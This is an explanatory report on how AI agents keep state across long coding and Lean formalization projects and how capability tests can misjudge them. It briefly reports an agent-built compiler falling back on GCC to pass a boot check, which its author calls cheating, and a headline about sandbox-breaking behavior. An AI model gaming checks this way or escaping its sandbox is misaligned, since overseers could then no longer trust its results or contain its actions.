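None of these five benchmarks has published results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. RealMem used GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, two and a half years ago. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from the late summer of 2025, and Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026. The small models in Momento and in the MAGE experiments are more recent, but they were never the strongest available. Only Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which MERIT used in its checks, come close to the current generation.

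The absolute scores therefore probably understate how well models would do in late 2026, especially on tasks that the tested model lacked the skill for. The results of comparing raw history with search may also have changed, since models have become much better at finding facts in long texts. MERIT's baseline of zero won't change, because no model can give the details of a refund that isn't in its input.

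### Successive changes to one codebase

A coding agent that extends its own program also has to build on its earlier decisions. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), 15 models worked on programs that grew over three to eight checkpoints. Each checkpoint began in a fresh container, and only the working directory carried over. The code got worse as the work continued. Better prompts reduced the initial structural damage by up to 62% and the initial wordiness by up to 35%, but quality still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint.

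Such problems also occur when an agent keeps the conversation. *FeatureArc* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, lets an agent keep one session and workspace while it extends a feature over two to ten stages. In stages that followed a failure, the ten agents tested did not notice the earlier error about 95% of the time, and their own tests rarely covered earlier stages. An agent that succeeded at 95% of stages and repaired only the 5% of errors it noticed would have a 61% success rate over ten stages, compared with 60% without repairs.

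A test of successive changes should also distinguish unfinished work from damage to existing work. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) does this with two measures: recall, the share of required changes that the agent made, and precision, the share of changed test results that are improvements rather than new failures. An agent can learn from a progress file that it hasn't built the discount codes yet, but it needs a test to find out whether adding them broke the order history.

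There is little evidence so far that notes or memory slow the decline. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a paired test in which reminding a small Gemma 4 coding agent of its last finding made no measurable difference, though this was a narrow form of memory and a weak model. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends a stricter comparison against an agent that gets the same observations, tools, budget and chances to repair its work but doesn't keep what it has learned. Otherwise, gains from extra attempts can be mistaken for gains from memory.

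Agents may also leave their memory unused. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents had memory tools that worked and instruction files that mentioned them 32 times, but they saved at most one note in each of five runs. In another run, the store held four relevant notes, and the agent never looked at them in 114 turns. When the harness put notes directly into the context window, agents opened the full entries within seconds and later replaced one that was outdated. These are only a few runs, but they support loading important notes automatically rather than waiting for the agent to ask.

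Other projects leave the reading or writing to the agent but prompt it at a fixed moment. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which compares memory systems on the histories of real repositories, connects A-Mem to Claude Code with a hook that prompts the agent at the start of a session to search its memory before each task and save new findings. *CoReMem* (2026) instead prompts the agent in the last turn of a session to write a note for whoever works on the repository next. Every entry begins with one of five labels: FILES, STATUS, VERIFY, DID or CONTEXT. The agent must record failed commands as carefully as successful ones, and any test command in the note has to work unchanged in a new session. Such a note could record the failed bulk import, but it has no label for constraints, so the agent would have to put the rule about the customer table under CONTEXT, as a fact about the repository.

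## Projects and capability tests that run for days or weeks

MemoryArena divides a task into at most 16 sessions. In February 2026, Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reported on a project that took nearly 2,000. In three larger projects later in the year, teams of agents rewrote famous mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Between them, these four projects show what can carry the state of a very long job:

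| | C compiler | Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system | Claude Opus 4.6 | Internal model close to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 | AxiomProver |
| Agents | 16 | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Duration | 2 weeks | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
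| Where agents found their tasks | Failing tests and lock files | A shared graph of statements | A shared database | A plan written by people, then one another's requests |
| What checked the work | Test suites and an established compiler | Lean | Lean | Lean |

### How 16 agents wrote a compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set AI agents to work on a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. It was meant to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. His harness restarted the agents in a loop and gave every session a fresh container, an isolated environment with no trace of earlier conversations. The agents had no internet access. They consumed 2 billion input tokens, wrote 140 million output tokens and cost just under $20,000, or about a million input tokens and $10 per session.

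No lead agent handed out work, and the agents had no channel for messages. They coordinated entirely through a shared git repository:

1. The agent copies the repository into its container and finds its bearings from the README and progress files, which the instructions tell every agent to update frequently.
2. It claims a task by adding a text file such as current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt. If two agents claim the same task, git forces the second to choose another.
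3. It does the work, merges the other agents' changes with its own, uploads the result and deletes the lock file.
4. The loop starts a new session in a new container.

The lock files record which work is under way, which an agent working alone doesn't need to record in its progress file. Agents stuck on a bug often also kept a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks. Ordinary compaction prompts don't include instructions to record this kind of information, but Carlini doesn't measure how much it helped later sessions.

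He put most of his own effort into the tests, because each new agent used them to find out what was broken. A test run printed only a few lines, to save room in the context window, and wrote the details to a log. Each error appeared on one line with its cause, so an agent could find it with a text search.

Agents also spent hours running tests if nothing stopped them, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a 1% or 10% sample of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had just broken something, but different agents got different samples. Sixteen agents with independent 10% samples would together cover about 81% of the tests, but with 1% samples they would cover only 15%, so the fast option can't replace a full run.

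While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel is one giant task, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the agents' compiler had mishandled at least one of its files, and the agent could narrow down which. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files. The agents wrote the compiler, but a person noticed that they had stopped making progress and redesigned the test.

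### Where the compiler stalled

The finished compiler built a working Linux kernel for three families of processors and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests for every commit and enforced them more strictly, but when he tried to fix the compiler's remaining weaknesses, new features and repairs still often broke other parts of it.

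Lost memory may have contributed to this. A new session starts without the reasoning behind functions written in earlier ones, and the agents often reimplemented existing functions, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. But he believed the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6, and even a model with a perfect record of the project might have struggled with 100,000 lines of interlocking code. Running the project without the progress files would have helped separate the two explanations, but he didn't do so.

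One remaining weakness is that the agents' compiler cannot produce small enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The code must fit into 32 kilobytes, and the compiler produced more than 60. It therefore calls GCC for that stage, which Carlini describes as cheating. Linux still starts, so a test that checks only whether it starts would accept this workaround.

### A shared graph for Fermat's Last Theorem

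Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. To formalize it, the agents had to write out every step that a human reader would fill in, along with much of the mathematics that Wiles took for granted.

The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory behind it, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The unit of work is a card, which holds one statement and, later, its proof:

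1. An agent splits a difficult statement into smaller ones and posts each as a card.
2. Other agents usually check that the new statements are true as written.
3. An agent asks the platform which unproved cards are ready and writes a proof for one. The proof may rely on the cards below it.
4. Lean checks the proof, and the platform marks the card as proved once everything beneath it is proved too.

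On the afternoon of the last day, a much simplified view of the top of the graph would have looked like this:

```text
Fermat's Last Theorem              open
  Mazur's theorem                  proved, day 5
  Langlands–Tunnell theorem        proved, day 11
  Modularity lifting               open
  Ribet's level lowering           open
```

An agent could choose its next task from the graph without knowing anything about earlier conversations. Each card also had a description in plain language, so agents could search for results to reuse. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, describes a step on the tenth day that the agents had expected to take weeks. An agent finished it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof it had written on Friday already contained the hard part.

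The agents also kept a shared plan with time estimates, which were often far off. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan listed one to three weeks of work remaining on Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening. A wrong estimate can lead agents to choose the wrong task, but it doesn't affect whether a theorem has been proved.

False statements were more dangerous, because an agent could spend days trying to prove one, and Lean doesn't report that a statement is false when an agent fails to prove it. The agents' reviews caught several false statements early. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, but another agent found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma.

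People intervened little during the run. They offered encouragement and set priorities, for example by asking for Mazur's theorem "to be done soon". The only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. But the agents had a published version of Wiles's argument to follow, and they adapted 106 files from two earlier formalization projects.

Prove2Me checks cards one at a time, so two proofs that each assumed the other's statement could both pass. Anthropic then rechecked the whole proof outside the platform, recompiling everything from source and testing the graph for circular dependencies.

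### The same theorem with an empty database

In the second run described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) removed Prove2Me and the researcher who had set priorities. Each of the 1,000 agents had its own virtual machine, a git branch and access to a shared SQL database. The researchers chose a database because it can handle simultaneous writes from many agents and Claude can already use one. The prompt named one agent as the lead and the other 999 as helpers, but left them to organize the work.

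A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes how the lead created five tables in the first ten minutes, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It split the 60 statements the team had to prove among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes, the agents had proved three. The lead then set aside 47 that helpers considered too hard for the available time and put nearly everyone on the other ten. Those took about 70 minutes.

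Later, the helpers increasingly created and claimed subtasks without waiting for the lead. The hardest piece was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. Once nearly everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they broke it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep. They completed it after 28.4 hours, and the final theorem followed 18 minutes later.

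The agents built a record much like the one Prove2Me had supplied. They used about 2 billion output tokens, compared with 6 billion for the first team, but this isn't a fair comparison of the two ways of storing state because the second team had a newer model and far more agents. It also started with definitions, 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that earlier work had proved, so it didn't have to discover as much of the plan. The run does show that a capable model can design a workable shared memory from general tools, at least when the problem divides into statements that a computer can check.

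### A human plan for the finite simple groups

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), agents formalized the classification under the direction of the company's engineers and mathematicians, who did considerably more of the planning than people had done in formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem.

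虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese account of the project, reports that the team divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks before the agents started. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, contains this initial blueprint and a map of the proof. During the run, lead agents broke up difficult arguments while others searched for existing results or wrote Lean code. An agent that needed an unproved result handed it to another agent, and the agents put all finished work into a shared repository.

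The agents wrote code so quickly that Lean couldn't recheck everything that depended on it fast enough, so Axiom's engineers had to build a distributed cache while the project was running. Prove2Me had reduced the same problem by keeping statements and proofs in separate files.

The project also needed a record of decisions, because the published proof contained errors. Most were minor, but 34 required a notable departure from the literature. The most serious was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the agents found a counterexample to a key claim. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians who had worked on the original classification. They devised another route, and AxiomProver proved the new result it required.

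Lean can verify that the new approach works but can't show why the team abandoned the old one, so a list of such changes is worth keeping with the code.

Axiom gave its agents more freedom in its next large project, formalizing the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports that the result has about 16 million lines of code. In Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, an Axiom staff member describes a loose hierarchy in which agents found many of their own tasks.

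### Why tests and proof checkers make lost memory cheaper

Lean passes every proof to a small program called the kernel, which applies fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, so an error that one version misses because of a bug is unlikely to get past the others. The kernel doesn't depend on any agent's notes, so if a progress file wrongly lists a theorem as proved, a fresh agent can find out by running Lean. An agent that forgets a method failed may try it again, but this uses up one more attempt and leaves the rest of the proof intact.

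A simple calculation shows how much this can save. Suppose a project needs n successful sessions and each succeeds with probability p. If a perfect check catches every failure at once, the agent repeats only the failed session, and the project takes n/p sessions on average. If failures come to light only at the end and the agent has to start again from the beginning, the average rises to n/pⁿ. With p = 95%, the results are as follows:

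| Sessions needed | Failures caught at once | Failures caught only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 53 | 650 |
| 100 | 105 | About 16,900 |

Real projects fall between the two columns. A late failure seldom ruins all the earlier work, and no test suite catches every mistake. In the compiler project, for example, the tests covered enough to keep 16 agents productive for two weeks but not enough to prevent damage to working features.

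A checker also verifies only what someone has specified. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' agents work on open mathematical problems, keeps a separate category for solutions to wrongly stated problems. A proof can also pass the check but fall short on quality. The first Fermat proof is correct, but it isn't in a form that Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs, would accept.

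Some software projects can be checked only in part. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. More than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The system starts on a laptop and has drivers, file storage, windows and an installer. Starting up tests the drivers, but it is a poor test of whether the login screen keeps intruders out or whether the file storage will still be intact after a year.

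Other long projects have hardly any automatic checks. No program can confirm that an agent's literature review covered the right studies, that its negotiation with a supplier respected a limit the owner mentioned two weeks ago, or that a business plan still rests on the current budget. A false note can stay in use until a person notices it. The success of the formalization projects is therefore weaker evidence about how agents would do on these tasks than the projects' length suggests.

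### How a capability test can understate what an agent could do

Evaluators run long tasks to find out what a model could do, including whether it could carry out a cyberattack, before others find out in practice. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, were among the outside groups that tested the model underlying both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them.

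A capability test that runs for days or weeks measures the model and its harness together. If the run outgrows the context window, the evaluator must end it, delete old text, compact the context (the default in the Institute's Inspect software) or let the agent keep notes. A model that fails after a poor summary might have succeeded with a progress file, and evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether the model or the harness caused the failure.

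An evaluator who had stopped after the early Fermat attempts, for example, would have concluded that the agents couldn't formalize the theorem. But they formalized it within 11 days of starting on a platform that kept track of their work. The platform also sped up Lean and made results easier to search, so better tracking was only part of the change. Still, the size of the underestimate matters more to an evaluator than its cause, because someone who wants to misuse a model can improve the harness too.

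A controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) tested four leading models on mathematics and software verification, both in Claude Code or Codex and in Maestro, a harness built for Lean proofs. Most proof systems record little about a failed attempt beyond the fact that it failed. In Maestro, an agent also reports why, and a coordinator that can see the whole proof decides whether to offer guidance, correct a false lemma or abandon a flawed branch. With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of 48 research-level theorems, while Claude Code proved 19.

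The coordinator and the better record of failures both contributed to the 15 additional proofs, and a specialized harness should have an advantage on Lean proofs. The comparison shows that results with a standard coding agent can fall well short of what the same model can do, but it doesn't show how much a general-purpose harness would gain on other work.

Equipment problems can also lower a score. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on a single machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Counting those runs as failures would have underestimated the agents' ability.

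### How the budget changes the result

A long test also needs a limit on time or tokens, and the result can depend heavily on where the evaluator sets it. After 28 hours of the second Fermat run, the agents had proved nearly all the other statements but not the main theorem. If the run had stopped there, a pass-or-fail score would have been zero, while a count of proved statements would have been close to the maximum.

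Progress in the first run was uneven. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth, out of a final total of roughly 30,000. They finished two of the deepest parts only in the last minute. An evaluator who extrapolated linearly from the success rate of the first few days would have expected a much later finish, and the agents' own plan was often too pessimistic as well.

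More tokens don't help every project equally. In both Fermat runs, extra tokens could go to separate statements, and Lean kept any progress. In the compiler project, adding agents stopped helping when they all worked on the same kernel bug, and helped again only after Carlini changed the test. A larger budget also can't make up for a model's limits. When Carlini gave the same project to earlier Claude models, those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 then wrote one that could.

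A single score at a single budget doesn't show these differences. An evaluator can learn more by recording partial progress at several points and continuing at least some runs after progress seems to have stopped. Reporting how much a person changed the tests or the harness during the run also helps, since Carlini's GCC comparison may have mattered more than several days of extra agent work.

### How the same test can overstate it

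A test can also give an agent advantages it wouldn't have elsewhere. The four projects had a goal that never changed, files that survived every session and a reliable way to find mistakes. Agents could recover much of what they forgot by reading the code, which is also why compaction has little effect on scores in some benchmarks. In the mathematical projects, agents could also follow arguments that people had already worked out.

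Companies are also more likely to publish projects that succeed, so these four projects can't show how often agents fail on work of similar size.

To test how an agent handles less orderly work, an evaluator can remove these advantages one at a time. For the web shop, the owner could forbid changes to the customer table in the first session, change the discount rules in the tenth and ask for a task that tempts the agent to edit the table in the twentieth. One group of agents would keep all their notes, another would keep only the code, and a third would have the full record. Each group would need the same model, tools and token budget. The evaluator would inspect the table after every session and test the discounts against the owner's latest rules, without showing the agents the results.
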